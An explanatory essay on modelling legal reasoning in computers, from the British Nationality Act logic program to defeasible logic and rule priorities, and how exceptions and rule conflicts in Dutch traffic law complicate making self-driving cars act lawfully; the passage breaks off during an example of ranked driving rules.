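# The classic problems of AI and law, and how they change when a machine must act lawfully by itself

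## How computers have been made to apply legal rules

AI and law is the research field that uses computers to model legal reasoning. Its programs work out whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, search for precedents, predict how a court will decide, or set out the arguments each side of a dispute could make. In 1957 the American legal scholar Layman Allen proposed that lawyers use symbolic logic to draft and interpret legal documents. A research community formed thirty years later. The first International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law met in Boston in 1987 and the field's journal followed in 1992, according to Governatori, Bench-Capon and colleagues in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*.

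In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists were building knowledge-based systems, programs that store expertise as if-then rules and apply them to a case. One famous system, MYCIN, dealt with the diagnosis and treatment of infectious diseases. The hard part was getting the rules from experts, since doctors cannot always explain how they reach a diagnosis. Law seemed to avoid this difficulty because legislatures write their rules down. As Henry Prakken recalls in *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law* (2016), early work in the field assumed that once the statute and the facts were put into a logical language, the computer could simply deduce the outcome.

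### The British Nationality Act as a program

In 1983 a group at Imperial College London set out to write a real statute, the British Nationality Act 1981, as a logic program. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that they chose the Act because it was controversial, created several new classes of citizenship, depended relatively little on other law, and had no case law yet. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two summer months without expert legal help. The complete translation came to roughly 500 rules. By December a self-contained part of about 150 rules was running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

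The group wrote the rules in Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of statements of the form "A if B and C". Section 1(1) of the *British Nationality Act 1981* makes a person a British citizen at birth on three conditions: the birth takes place in the United Kingdom, it takes place after the Act has come into force (on 1 January 1983), and at least one parent is at that time a British citizen or "settled" in the country. In slightly simplified form, the rule looks like this:

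```
X acquires British citizenship on date D under section 1(1)
    if  X's place of birth is in the United Kingdom
    and X's date of birth is D
    and D is 1 January 1983 or later
    and some parent of X qualifies on D
```

X and D are variables that the program fills in for each case. Further rules define when a parent "qualifies" and what "settled" means. There is even a rule that a father or a mother is a parent, because the program has no other way to derive it.

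In one published run, the program tests whether a person named Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. It starts from that conclusion and works backwards through the conditions that would establish it. At the program's prompts, the user enters Peter's date of birth, 3 May 1983, and answers that he has not died and that he was born in the United Kingdom. When prompted for the name of Peter's father, the user types "why" instead. The program then displays the chain of rules that makes the father relevant: a father is a parent, a parent who was a British citizen on 3 May 1983 qualifies, and a child with a qualifying parent acquires citizenship. The user then enters the father's name, William, and his date of birth, 1 March 1952.

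William is too old to have become a citizen under section 1(1), so the program looks for another route and finds section 11(1). Under that section, people who already held the older citizenship "of the United Kingdom and Colonies" and had the right to live in Britain became British citizens on the day the Act took effect. The program therefore asks the user whether, on the previous day, 31 December 1982, William held the older citizenship and had what the Immigration Act 1971 called the right of abode. The user answers yes to both. The program then treats Peter as still a citizen unless it can show that he has ceased to be one (programmers call this negation as failure), and the user confirms that he has neither renounced his citizenship nor been deprived of it. The program reports that Peter is a British citizen under section 1(1). If the user types "how", it displays the rule it applied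 and the four conditions it found satisfied, and the user can ask for the grounds of each condition in turn.

Writing this rule took much trial and error. The first version concluded only that X is a British citizen, but section 1(3) depends on *which* subsection made someone a citizen, so the conclusion had to include the subsection. Later sections treated a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married. "Parent of" therefore had to become "parent of, on a given date" in every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues admit that it was largely a matter of luck whether a change was easy or forced a major restructuring. The *British Nationality Act 1981* has since been amended, and the subsection behind this rule now also covers births in a "qualifying territory", which the rule does not.

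### What the program left to people

Very little of what the user typed in was bare fact, though a date of birth roughly counts. Whether William had the right of abode is a question of law, and Sergot and colleagues class it among the questions for an expert, or for a second program that formalises the 1971 Act. The program did not read passports or residence records, so somebody had to read them first and sort their contents into the statute's categories. This work is called legal classification, which means deciding whether facts or conduct fall under a legal category.

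People also had to interpret the Act's vague terms. The Act does not define phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumed that the vague condition held and attached it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character", leaving the reader to decide whether he is. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, a review by a research project on computational law, describes this slightly differently, with the user confirming the vague term. On either account a person makes the judgement, and the review warns that only courts and tribunals can settle with authority what such a term means, so a user's reading may differ from theirs. The program handled official discretion similarly. The Act allows the Secretary of State to extend a twelve-month period to six years in special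 circumstances, and the program has a separate rule for this with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has decided to do so.

The Imperial College program was an experiment, and no real case depended on its answers. In the government offices that later adopted similar programs, the official with authority over the case decides whether to follow the program's recommendation or depart from it on grounds outside the statute. Prakken concludes that these systems automate "the logic of regulations" and leave legal judgement to the officials.

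### Benefits, taxes and the argument about cases

With that division of labour, rule-based programs did well in the administration of social benefits and taxes. Prakken traces their success to two common reasons why officials make mistakes when handling applications. They do not know all the relevant regulations, and they get confused by the structure of the ones they do know, with its nested "and"s and "or"s, calculations and cross-references. A computer does not skip articles or make arithmetic mistakes. Most applications are also routine, and there are many of them, so a program is worth building. The computer did not need to understand the claimant's life, because the official had already described it in the terms of the regulations and could still reject an absurd result.

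Other researchers thought the rule-builders had left out the interesting part, which was how courts interpret the rules. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, so they write in general terms, and courts decide case by case what those terms cover. At some point, in a phrase from Anne Gardner's 1987 work, "the rules run out". The Boston conference and the 1991 conference each held a panel on rules versus cases. Governatori and colleagues describe the main alternative to rules, a program called HYPO that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley developed for American trade-secrets law. HYPO compares a new dispute with decided ones and generates arguments for both sides. Rissland's next system, CABARET, built with David Skalak, combined rules and cases to handle a tax deduction for people who work from home. The statute has an orderly set of conditions, which suit rules, but one of them is that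 the taxpayer use the home office "exclusively" as the "principal place of business", and only earlier decisions show what those words cover. Using rules for the conditions and cases to interpret their terms has since become the accepted way to represent a field of law.

HYPO produced arguments for its user to assess, and as of 2016 Prakken knew of no law firm that used the kind of argument assistant its designers had imagined. He listed three kinds of practical success: supporting large volumes of routine decisions, retrieving legal information, and predicting outcomes in narrow fields with many consistent precedents. In all three, a person reads the output before it has any effect.

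### Six problems on Dutch roads

The builders of these systems kept running into the same problems. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Prakken lists these problems and then looks for each one in Dutch traffic law.

That law has two main sources. The Road Traffic Act 1994 (Wegenverkeerswet, or WVW) is a statute whose Article 5 forbids anyone, in very broad terms, to cause danger on the road or impede traffic. The Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990 (Reglement verkeersregels en verkeerstekens, or RVV) rank below the statute and contain the detailed rules on lanes, priority, speed, lights and signs. They took effect on 1 November 1991, according to Rijkswaterstaat's guide for Dutch road authorities, *Vraagbaak RVV 1990 en BABW*.

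Dutch traffic law is good test material. Road users must coordinate within seconds, so the rules are mostly concrete and rarely depend on anyone's state of mind. The body of law is fairly small and, in Prakken's judgement, does not change often. The drafters deliberately separated general rules from their exceptions and specified which rule prevails in many conflicts. The results should also apply fairly well elsewhere, since Prakken finds the main features similar in other Western countries, especially European ones. The royal decree that created the RVV, *Reglement verkeersregels en verkeerstekens 1990* (Staatsblad, 1990), cites the Vienna road traffic convention of 1968 among its grounds. Traffic law is thus easier for a machine to apply than most law, and a difficulty that arises even here is unlikely to disappear in contract law or the law of war.

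The six problems, each with an example from the road, are these:

- An exception is a circumstance in which a rule's stated conditions hold but its conclusion does not follow. Article 3 RVV obliges drivers to keep as far to the right as possible, yet in a traffic jam on a motorway Article 13 releases them from that duty.
- In a rule conflict, two applicable rules demand incompatible things. Drivers must not block a junction (Article 14 RVV), and they must obey a police officer (Article 82), who may order them to stop on one.
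- Open texture is the possibility that a term with clear cases meets a new case its past use does not settle. In the official English translation, the Government of the Netherlands' *Road Traffic Signs and Regulations in the Netherlands* (2024), the driver of a motor vehicle is "any person in charge" of it, which leaves it open who, if anyone, is the driver of a car that steers itself.
- Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary along a scale. Article 32 RVV forbids full-beam headlights when a driver follows another vehicle "at a short distance", and gives no number of metres.
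- Rules change, and a program that contains the old text goes on applying it. A decree in Staatsblad (1994) rewrote the clause of Article 1 RVV on driving instructors and examiners in cars with dual controls.
- Many rules presuppose commonsense knowledge that they do not contain. Drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty (Article 49 RVV), and the drafters trusted them to know such a person when they saw one.

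### When the machine has to act

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Its programmer has not specified everything it will do; its behaviour comes from more general abilities, such as detecting obstacles and planning a route. The self-driving car is the obvious example. Prakken adds programs that trade on financial markets, refrigerators that order food and so must respect contract law, and care robots, which may spill coffee over a patient's tablet or fail to bring medicine on time.

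The law regulates all of these activities when people carry them out. In two papers, Prakken asks how useful the experience of AI and law is when a machine carries them out instead. These papers were the first to compare the old task with the new one in this form, though Leenes and Lucivero had examined the legal side in 2014, and Prakken names their article as an inspiration. He separates this question from the debate about whether a machine can be legally responsible. Even if the owner or manufacturer is responsible for everything the car does, they still need a car that obeys the law.

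The difficulty lies in the three jobs that the older programs left to people. Under the RVV, a car may use the hard shoulder of a motorway only in an emergency. An advisory program could handle that rule in one line, because its user would enter that the strip of asphalt is a hard shoulder and that the situation is an emergency, and would then decide what to do about the answer. A self-driving car has camera images and a warning from one of its own components. It must recognise the hard shoulder, decide whether such a fault is an emergency, and steer or not steer, all within a few seconds and usually with nobody able to overrule it. Prakken's comparison raises the question of how each of the six problems changes when the machine must do all three jobs. Exceptions, which the Imperial College program seemed to handle neatly, are a good place to begin.

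## Exceptions to rules

Even the Dutch rule on keeping right and its exception for motorway traffic jams can produce a contradiction in classical logic, the kind mathematicians use for proofs. Suppose a programmer enters Article 3 RVV as "every driver on a public road must keep right" and Article 13 as "a driver in a motorway traffic jam need not keep right". A driver in a jam is also on a public road, so the program can prove both that she must keep right and that she need not. It can then prove any other statement, including that she must drive on the left, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

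The obvious repair is to write the exception into the rule, so that a driver on a public road must keep right if she is *not* in a motorway traffic jam. This removes the contradiction, but the program must now prove that she is not in a jam before it can apply the rule. The University of Halle's lecture slides *Negation* illustrate the difficulty with a library database. A book is available if the library owns it and it is not on loan. Suppose the library owns a book, and the only recorded loan is of a different one. In classical logic, it still does not follow that the first book is available, because a missing loan record does not prove that there is no loan. A traffic rule with ten exceptions would need ten such proofs every time a car applied it.

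Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Lawyers use nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. For example, they conclude that the driver must keep right, but drop that conclusion when they learn about the jam. A rule that supports this kind of reasoning is called defeasible, and its conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it.

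### "Not shown" becomes "not so"

The Imperial College program dealt with exceptions through negation as failure, the technique that let it treat Peter as still a citizen. To establish "not A", the program first tries every way it has of proving A. If they all fail, it counts "not A" as established. For the rule on keeping right, a program of this type looks like this:

```
driver must keep right
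    if  driver is on a public road
    and not (driver is exempt from Article 3)

driver is exempt from Article 3
    if  driver is on a motorway
    and driver is in a traffic jam
```

Suppose the program has two facts: the driver is on a public road, and that road is a motorway. To determine whether she must keep right, it first confirms that she is on a public road. It then tries to prove that she is exempt. The motorway condition is met, but the program has no fact about a traffic jam and no rule for deriving one, so the proof fails. The program therefore treats her as not exempt and concludes that she must keep right.

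Now somebody adds the fact that she is in a traffic jam. The same attempt succeeds, the second condition of the main rule fails, and the program no longer concludes that she must keep right. Both rules and both original facts are still there. (An alternative is to leave the two articles as separate rules and give Article 13 priority.)

Legislation often states a general rule and then its exceptions. In section 11 of the British Nationality Act, which made Peter's father William a citizen, the second subsection excludes some people who would qualify under the first. The Imperial College group wrote this exception as a separate condition and had the program treat it as inapplicable to William unless something showed otherwise.

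### Where the assumption fits a statute

Robert Kowalski (1989) reviewed the group's work in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* and identified the main weakness of the technique. A programmer who writes "a driver is exempt *if* she is in a motorway jam" has stated one way of being exempt. Under negation as failure, the rule also means that she is exempt *only if* she is in such a jam, whether or not anybody intended it.

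Sometimes the legislature did intend a conclusion to count as false whenever the rules fail to establish it. Section 37(4) of the British Nationality Act 1981 rules out any way of becoming a Commonwealth citizen other than those in the Act itself. If the program includes all of those ways and each of them fails, the person does not have the status. Kowalski proposes that the programmer declare which definitions are complete, and that negation as failure be allowed only for those. *The Logic of Logic Programming* (2023) argues that where the rules form a complete definition, negation as failure is classical negation. That helps explain why the technique did well with nationality law, since a legal status exists only through the rules that confer it.

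Negation as failure can give the wrong result for foundlings. Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, a program that uses negation as failure throughout finds no qualifying parent and concludes that the infant has none. It then treats this conclusion as showing the contrary, and refuses citizenship to the infants the section protects. The presumption should fail if the infant is known to have no qualifying parent, but not merely because none is known. The Imperial College group avoided the problem by having the user supply the negative information about the parents, and only after both had been identified. They also noticed that if the parents turned up later and neither qualified, the program would have to withdraw the child's citizenship,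 a situation the Act made no provision for.

Even exceptions stated explicitly in the text take some work to encode. Section 40 allows the Secretary of State to deprive certain people of citizenship, and its fifth subsection forbids this unless he is satisfied that it is not conducive to the public good for them to remain citizens. The power and the prohibition could contradict each other if they were entered as two separate statements. The section makes the power "subject to" its other provisions, so Kowalski turns the prohibition into an extra condition of each rule that grants the power.

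That method needs a rule to attach the condition to, which is missing in the case of section 50(5). Under this section, time spent in the country in breach of the immigration laws does not count as ordinary residence, but the Act never fully defines "ordinarily resident". The programmer has to find every place where the Act relies on the term and add the condition there, which is harder in a long text. The job is still finite, because the drafters spelled out the exception.

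### When the exception calls for judgement

A general exception clause states an exception in broad terms, such as necessity or danger to traffic, which somebody has to interpret in each case. In *On how AI & law can help autonomous systems obey the law*, Prakken mentions self-defence and force majeure (roughly, circumstances beyond a person's control). He also cites a provision of Dutch civil law that sets aside statutory rules between debtors and creditors where applying them would be unreasonable.

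The most important such clause for Dutch roads is Article 5 WVW, the broad ban on endangering or impeding traffic. Prakken finds that it is a fallback prohibition, covering dangerous or obstructive driving that no specific rule of the RVV forbids. He also finds that it is an implicit exception to all the specific rules, because the WVW ranks above the RVV. If doing what the RVV requires or permits would cause danger, the driver must not do it. For example, if a cyclist has fallen at the right-hand edge of the road, Article 5 overrides the duty to keep right under Article 3 RVV, because keeping right would take the car towards him.

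Police in California stopped a Google car for driving 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a long queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph on such roads for safety reasons. A California rule similar to the fallback prohibition forbids driving so slowly as to impede normal traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation. Prakken concludes that the car would have broken Article 5 in the Netherlands. He does not count this as an exception to the speed limit, because a limit of 35 mph forbids driving faster but does not permit every lower speed.

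Putting Article 5 into the program above takes two lines:

```
driver is exempt from Article 3
    if  keeping right would cause danger
```

The logic is fine, but the program now needs rules for deciding when something would cause danger. Without them, every attempt to prove danger fails, and by negation as failure the program concludes that keeping right is safe. The RVV is of limited help. Its detailed rules spell out much of what safe driving means, as Prakken points out, but Article 5 matters most where those rules don't cover the situation or where following them would be dangerous. He concludes that with clauses such as this one "the classification and interpretation problem will be too big" for rule-based techniques.

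The necessity defence is harder still. A general principle of Dutch criminal law allows a person to break a criminal provision if necessary to protect a legitimate interest. Prakken's example is a driver who safely crosses a red light while taking a wounded person to hospital. To apply the principle, somebody has to judge how serious the wound is, whether the minutes saved matter, whether the junction is clear enough, and whether there was a better way to get help. A list of qualifying injuries would settle only part of this, since the same wound may justify crossing an empty junction but not a busy one. Because this is a legal exception, a driver who meets its conditions acts lawfully, unlike one who commits a breach that people merely tolerate.

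The ordinary meaning of the words does not always give the right answer either. Under Article 185 WVW, the owner of a motor vehicle has to pay for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists unless the accident was due to force majeure. The Dutch Supreme Court has held that a sudden technical failure is not force majeure, although the ordinary meaning of the term seems to cover it. Unusual weather generally does not count either, and the courts expect drivers to allow for cyclists without lights and people who suddenly cross the road. If the victim is under fourteen, the courts almost never accept the defence. Prakken finds the decisions too varied to yield clear rules.

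Programs that advise officials can leave such clauses open. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues, 2023) describes one that helps allocate secondary-school places in Madrid. The allocation takes into account how close a family lives or works to a school. Educational districts determine what counts as close, except in cases of force majeure. The regulations do not define force majeure in advance, but a storm that makes a school unusable would qualify. The program checks the fixed criteria, sets out the lawful options with reasons for each, and leaves the choice to the competent authority. A self-driving car at a red light with a bleeding passenger has to make the choice itself.

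### Exceptions that nobody foresaw

In 1880 a New York farmer named Francis Palmer made a will that left small legacies to his two daughters and the rest of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Palmer then remarried and showed some intention of changing the will, and in 1882 Elmer, aged sixteen, poisoned him. The daughters sued to stop Elmer from inheriting. The will was valid, and New York's statutes on wills contained no exception for murderers.

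Judge Earl's majority opinion in *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889) concedes that these statutes, "if literally construed", give the property to the murderer, Elmer. Earl refused to construe them that way. He reasoned that lawmakers cannot set down every case in advance, so a judge should imagine asking them whether they meant to include this one. He cited a law of Bologna that severely punished anyone who drew blood in the streets, but did not apply to a barber who opened a patient's vein. He also relied on the common-law maxim that no one may profit from his own wrong, and Elmer got nothing.

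Prakken uses the case to show what a rule-based program cannot do, and remarks that every lawyer understands that the killing is a reason not to apply the inheritance law. But in the actual case, trained lawyers who had all the facts disagreed about whether the exception existed. The referee who first heard the case and the first court of appeal had both decided for Elmer, and Judge Gray dissented from Earl's ruling. Gray felt the moral force of the daughters' claim but held that the matter "does not lie within the domain of conscience", because the legislature had prescribed exactly how a will could be revoked and none of those things had happened. The lawyers disagreed about how far judges may go beyond the words of a statute, and a program that has only those words cannot address that question.

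Prakken explains why Elmer still inherits after we add the maxim to the program, so that an heir inherits under a valid will *unless he would profit from his own wrong*. The program has the facts that Elmer killed Francis and that the will names Elmer, but it has no rule connecting killing a grandfather and inheriting from him with profiting from a wrong. It therefore cannot prove that Elmer would profit from his own wrong, and under negation as failure it concludes that he would not.

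A programmer can add the missing rule, that an heir profits from his own wrong if he killed the person who made the will. That rule covers Elmer's case but not every variation. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) reports on a man who stood to receive his victim's estate through his wife, who had since died. The added rule would not have stopped him, because he had not killed the person from whom he would inherit. The court barred him by applying the maxim. In 2001 Judge Ciparick, writing for New York's highest court, had to decide whether the maxim also disinherits a killer's own heirs, who had done nothing wrong. Courts sometimes disagree on such variations. Earl cited, and rejected, a North Carolina decision that let a widow keep her share of her husband's property although she had been an accessory to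 his murder. New rules record judgements that courts have already made, so they do not give the program the judgement it needs for a new kind of case.

### When nobody checks the result

A machine that acts by itself may lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rule that a bus may cross a railway if no train is approaching. With negation as failure, the bus crosses when it has no evidence of a train, even if that is because its sensors are faulty and sending nothing. *Hybrid MKNF with Classical Negation in the Rule Component* (2026) similarly argues that a program should not infer that a runway is free just because it has no obstacle data, since the data may be missing or late.

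In a benefits office, a fact is usually missing because the applicant did not mention it, and an official can ask. On the road, neither asking nor Kowalski's remedy of declaring a list complete will work. His remedy works for citizenship because a legislature can decide which ways of becoming a citizen exist, but a programmer cannot ensure that a camera has detected every obstacle by declaring its list complete.

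Logic programming does have an answer to part of this. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second kind of "not" to the language, so that a program can distinguish "there is no proof of a train" from "there is proof that no train is coming". *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) uses the distinction in a small program for a railway crossing:

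| What the program can prove | What it does |
|---|---|
| No train is approaching | Cross |
| A train is approaching | Wait |
| Neither | Listen |

The third row matters just after a train has passed. If the program then records that no train is approaching, it will cross, possibly in front of a second train. It should record only that it no longer has evidence of an approaching train.

A car cannot wait for proof that every exception is absent, though. Before applying the rule on keeping right, it would have to prove that there was no jam, no police officer directing it elsewhere and no danger of any kind, and it would hardly ever finish. Slowing down to gather more evidence is the equivalent of listening, but a car that does so at every junction may impede traffic and so break Article 5. The designer therefore has to decide, for each condition, whether the car may treat it as false when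 its truth is unknown. That decision depends largely on the consequences of a wrong guess. A car that never recognises necessity stays within the traffic rules, because necessity only permits the driver to cross the red light, but the passenger may suffer as a result. Article 5 requires the driver to depart from the specific rule, so a car that overlooks the danger breaks the law by following the RVV.

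The second "not" doesn't help with an exception that nobody foresaw. Every relevant fact was known in Elmer's case, so better sensors would not have helped. A person has to recognize that the rule gives the wrong result, and a car on the road usually has no official to do so. Palmer's daughters lost twice before the third court granted the exception, but the estate could still be awarded to them. If a car follows a rule into a collision, a later ruling that the rule did not apply comes too late to protect the people involved.

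## Rules that conflict

Drafters who write an exception usually make clear which rule it limits. But rules can also conflict even though neither was written as an exception to the other. For example, Article 14 of the RVV forbids drivers to block a junction, but Article 82 requires them to obey an officer who tells them to stop on one. A program that applies the RVV therefore needs some way to rank its rules.

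### Higher, later and more specific law

Lawyers settle many conflicts with three old principles. Under *lex superior*, a higher law prevails over a lower one, as a statute does over a regulation. Under *lex posterior*, a later law prevails over an earlier one. Under *lex specialis*, a more specific rule prevails over a more general one.

Most conflicts between rules within the RVV can be resolved by preferring the more specific rule. Article 15 requires drivers at a junction to give priority to traffic from the right, with some exceptions. For example, everyone must give way to trams. The 1990 text in Staatsblad had a further exception, under which cyclists gave way to motor vehicles. Article 45 cancelled that exception at junctions inside an *erf*, a residential zone where cars must drive at walking pace. A cyclist coming from the right thus had priority under the general rule, lost it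 to a car under the exception, and got it back inside the zone. A program that always prefers the more specific rule gets all three cases right. In the 1990s Den Haan, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, built a program that resolved conflicts this way. According to Prakken, it covered only the articles on drivers' place on the road and on giving way.

The later-law principle matters less here, because an amendment normally replaces the old text. Article 21 set the motorway limit at 120 km/h in 1990, and the 2024 translation by the Government of the Netherlands gives 130 km/h, but the two limits were never in force together. The principle matters when a legislature passes a new law without repealing an older, incompatible one.

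The principles can also conflict. Specificity would favour the detailed RVV rules over Article 5 WVW, but Prakken gives priority to Article 5 because it is the higher law. Similarly, lawyers usually let an old specific rule survive a new general one, unless the legislature meant the new rule to replace it. A program therefore needs a ranking of the principles as well as the rules.

### The ranking inside the RVV

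The RVV also contains priority rules of its own:

- Instructions from authorised officers prevail over signs and rules (Article 84).
- Traffic signs prevail over traffic rules where the two are incompatible (Article 63).
- Temporary signs prevail over permanent ones (Article 63a).
- Traffic lights prevail over signs that regulate priority (Article 64).
- Where several speed limits conflict, the lowest one counts (Article 63b).

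When a car approaches a junction and another car is coming from the right, Article 15 requires the first car to give way. If a sign makes its road a priority road, it may go first. But if the traffic light is red, it must stop, even on a priority road. If an officer in the middle of the junction waves it on, it must go despite the red light. The regulation determines the result at every step, although each step reverses the one before.

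Speed limits can conflict in a milder way. A lorry in a town is subject to both the 50 km/h limit for built-up areas and the 80 km/h limit for lorries. Neither rule is more specific than the other, since one is about the place and the other about the vehicle, but a lorry that keeps to 50 km/h obeys both.

Even so, a programmer cannot have the program always choose the lowest limit in the regulation. Article 22a mentions roads in built-up areas with a limit of 70 km/h. If the program compared a 70 sign with the general limit for towns and chose the lower, it would never apply the 70 km/h limit. Presumably the sign must first replace the general limit under Article 63, and the program then chooses the lowest of the remaining limits. The order in which it applies the priority rules therefore affects the result.

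### How a program applies a priority

Once the rules are ranked, the program needs a procedure for using the ranking. Prakken thinks that AI and law has "essentially" solved this part of the problem. One method he recommends is defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s. In this logic, a conclusion holds if some rule supports it and every opposing rule either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule. Researchers have since used defeasible logic to encode Queensland's overtaking rules.

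In the exact condition, q is a conclusion and ~q is its opposite. +Δq means that q follows from the facts and strict rules, which have no exceptions. +∂q means that q holds defeasibly. A minus sign, as in −∂q, means that the program has shown it cannot prove q in that way, much as in negation as failure. R[q] is the set of rules with the conclusion q, A(r) is the set of conditions of rule r, and t > s means that rule t has priority over rule s.

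```
+∂q holds if
     (1)  +Δq
or   (2)  all of the following hold:
          (a) some rule r in R[q] has +∂a for every a in A(r)
          (b) −Δ~q
          (c) for every rule s in R[~q], either
                 some a in A(s) has −∂a,
              or some rule t in R[q] has t > s
                 and +∂a for every a in A(t)
```

(The full logic also has rules that can only block a conclusion, which this version leaves out.) For the officer at the junction, two rules and one priority are enough:

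```
r14:  car is on a junction          ⇒  driver must not stop here
r82:  officer signals her to stop   ⇒  driver must stop here
r82 > r14      (Article 84)
```

The program tries to prove that the driver must stop. There are no strict rules here, so part (1) fails and clause (b), which concerns strict opposition, is satisfied. The officer is signalling, so r82 applies and clause (a) holds. The only opposing rule is r14. Its condition is true because the car is on a junction, but r82 has priority over it, so clause (c) also holds. The program concludes that the driver must stop.

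The program must also be unable to prove the opposite, "must not stop". It can't prove this because, although rule r14 supports it, r82 opposes it, r82's condition is true, and no stronger rule defeats r82. If the officer goes away, the program can no longer prove r82's condition, so it concludes "must not stop" from r14. If the officer stays but the programmer deletes r82's priority over r14, the two rules block each other, and the program can prove neither conclusion.

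### Priorities turned into exceptions

Prakken's worked example has three rules: the duty to keep right (Article 3), the release from that duty in a traffic jam (Article 13), and the duty to follow an officer's instructions (Article 82). His version of Article 13 covers only motorways. The article itself covers any carriageway with several lanes in the same direction, so the rules here follow the regulation. With priorities, they look like this:

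```
Article 3:   if   driving on a public road
             then must keep to the rightmost lane
Article 13:  if   in a jam, with several lanes in the same direction
             then need not keep to the rightmost lane
Article 82:  if   an officer directs the driver to do X
             then must do X

Article 82 > Article 3,  Article 82 > Article 13     (Article 84)
Article 13 > Article 3                               (specificity)
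```

This version stays close to the law. Each article is one rule, and a separate list gives the priorities between them. In a traffic jam, Articles 3 and 13 both apply, but Article 13 takes priority, so the driver may choose her lane. If an officer then directs her to keep right, Article 82 overrides Article 13 and she must keep right.

The same content can go into the rules themselves as explicit exceptions. Prakken calls this compiling the priorities away:

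```
Article 3:   if   driving on a public road
             and  no exception to Article 3
             then must keep to the rightmost lane
Article 13:  if   in a jam, with several lanes in the same direction
             and  no exception to Article 13
             then need not keep to the rightmost lane

Exception to Article 3 if and only if
             in a jam, with several lanes in the same direction
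          or an officer directs the driver out of the rightmost lane
          or (any further exceptions)
Exception to Article 13 if and only if
             an officer directs the driver to keep right
          or (any further exceptions)
```

Article 82 stays as it was. The answers are the same as before, but nobody has to look up a priority to find them.

The compiled version helps the car's designer. Suppose she wants the car to take the fastest-moving lane in a jam. In the first version, Article 13 seems to allow this, but a stronger rule elsewhere in the RVV or in the WVW could override it, so she cannot cite one rule to show that her design is lawful. In the compiled version she can, because Article 13 and its list of exceptions contain every condition that matters. She can also see from the list what the car has to detect. If it cannot recognise an officer's gesture, the fastest-lane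 policy is not legally safe to use.

She does have to finish the lists of exceptions. The list for Article 3 should include Article 17, which lets drivers who are about to turn left move towards the middle of the road, and Article 47, which lets motorists leave the right-hand side on a roundabout and just before it.

Doing this by hand is error-prone, and Prakken's compiled version seems to contain a mistake. Its exception to Article 13 covers an officer who directs the driver *not* to keep right, but that order is compatible with Article 13, under which she need not keep right anyway. An order to keep right does conflict with Article 13, and the printed rules have no exception for it. When an officer gives that order, the rules therefore imply both that she must keep right, under Article 82, and that she need not, under Article 13. Prakken proposes writing the version with priorities by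 hand and having a computer translate it. He cites work from 2000 by James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub, who did this systematically for a related logic. A formal version would also let legislative drafters test whether the priority principles settle every conflict in the regulation.

### Special manoeuvres

Leenes and Lucivero warned in 2014 that the established principles would not resolve some subtler conflicts. Prakken is more optimistic about Dutch traffic law, although he found one conflict that no statutory principle settled.

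Article 54 requires drivers who carry out a special manoeuvre to let all other traffic go first. Its examples include pulling away, reversing, turning round, driving out of an exit and changing lanes. Suppose a car reverses into a junction from the right of an approaching van. Article 15 requires the van to give priority to traffic from the right, but Article 54 requires the reversing car to let the van go first, so each driver has to wait for the other.

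None of the three principles resolves the conflict. Both articles are in the same regulation, and both were already in the 1990 decree. Neither is a special case of the other, since Article 15 also applies to drivers who are going straight and Article 54 also applies away from junctions. According to Prakken, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Article 54 overrides all the other priority rules, so the reversing car must wait.

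Prakken's paper places Article 54 in the WVW, but it belongs to the RVV. It appears in the 1990 decree, and Kifid's *Uitspraak 2024 0552* (2024), a ruling by the Dutch complaints body for financial services, quotes it as an RVV provision that bears on liability in a dispute with an insurer. The wrong label does little harm in a paper, but a program that used it would treat Article 54 as higher law. The program would rank Article 54 above Article 15 without needing the Supreme Court, and also above traffic signs, which under Article 63 prevail over ordinary rules. A lawyer who read the output might not notice the error, because the program would still reach the right result for the van and the reversing car.

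### When "undecided" is no answer

The Supreme Court's ruling puts Article 54 above other rules, but the article can apply to two drivers at once. On a three-lane road, one car moves from the left lane into a gap in the middle lane just as another moves into it from the right. Because both are changing lanes, Article 54 requires each to let the other go first.

A program that advises a lawyer can usefully report that the rules conflict and no priority applies, and a court can decide later. A moving car has to act before then, and even keeping its speed and direction is a choice with legal consequences. Always giving way does not fully solve the problem. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of methods for lawful automated driving, points out that a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop might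 sit there forever, because human drivers expect some assertiveness.

In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed the rulebook, a method for choosing what a self-driving car does when it cannot obey every rule. Each rule assigns every possible trajectory (a path together with its timing) a number for how badly the trajectory breaks that rule, with zero meaning full compliance. The designer ranks the rules, and the car compares trajectories on the highest-ranked rule first. It moves to the next rule only if there is a tie.

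In an invented case, a lorry has broken down in the car's lane and its driver is standing beside it. A solid line separates the car from the oncoming lane, and Article 76 RVV forbids crossing that line. The repair will take ten minutes. The designer has ranked three rules in this order: stay at least 1.5 metres from people, do not cross a solid line, do not delay traffic.

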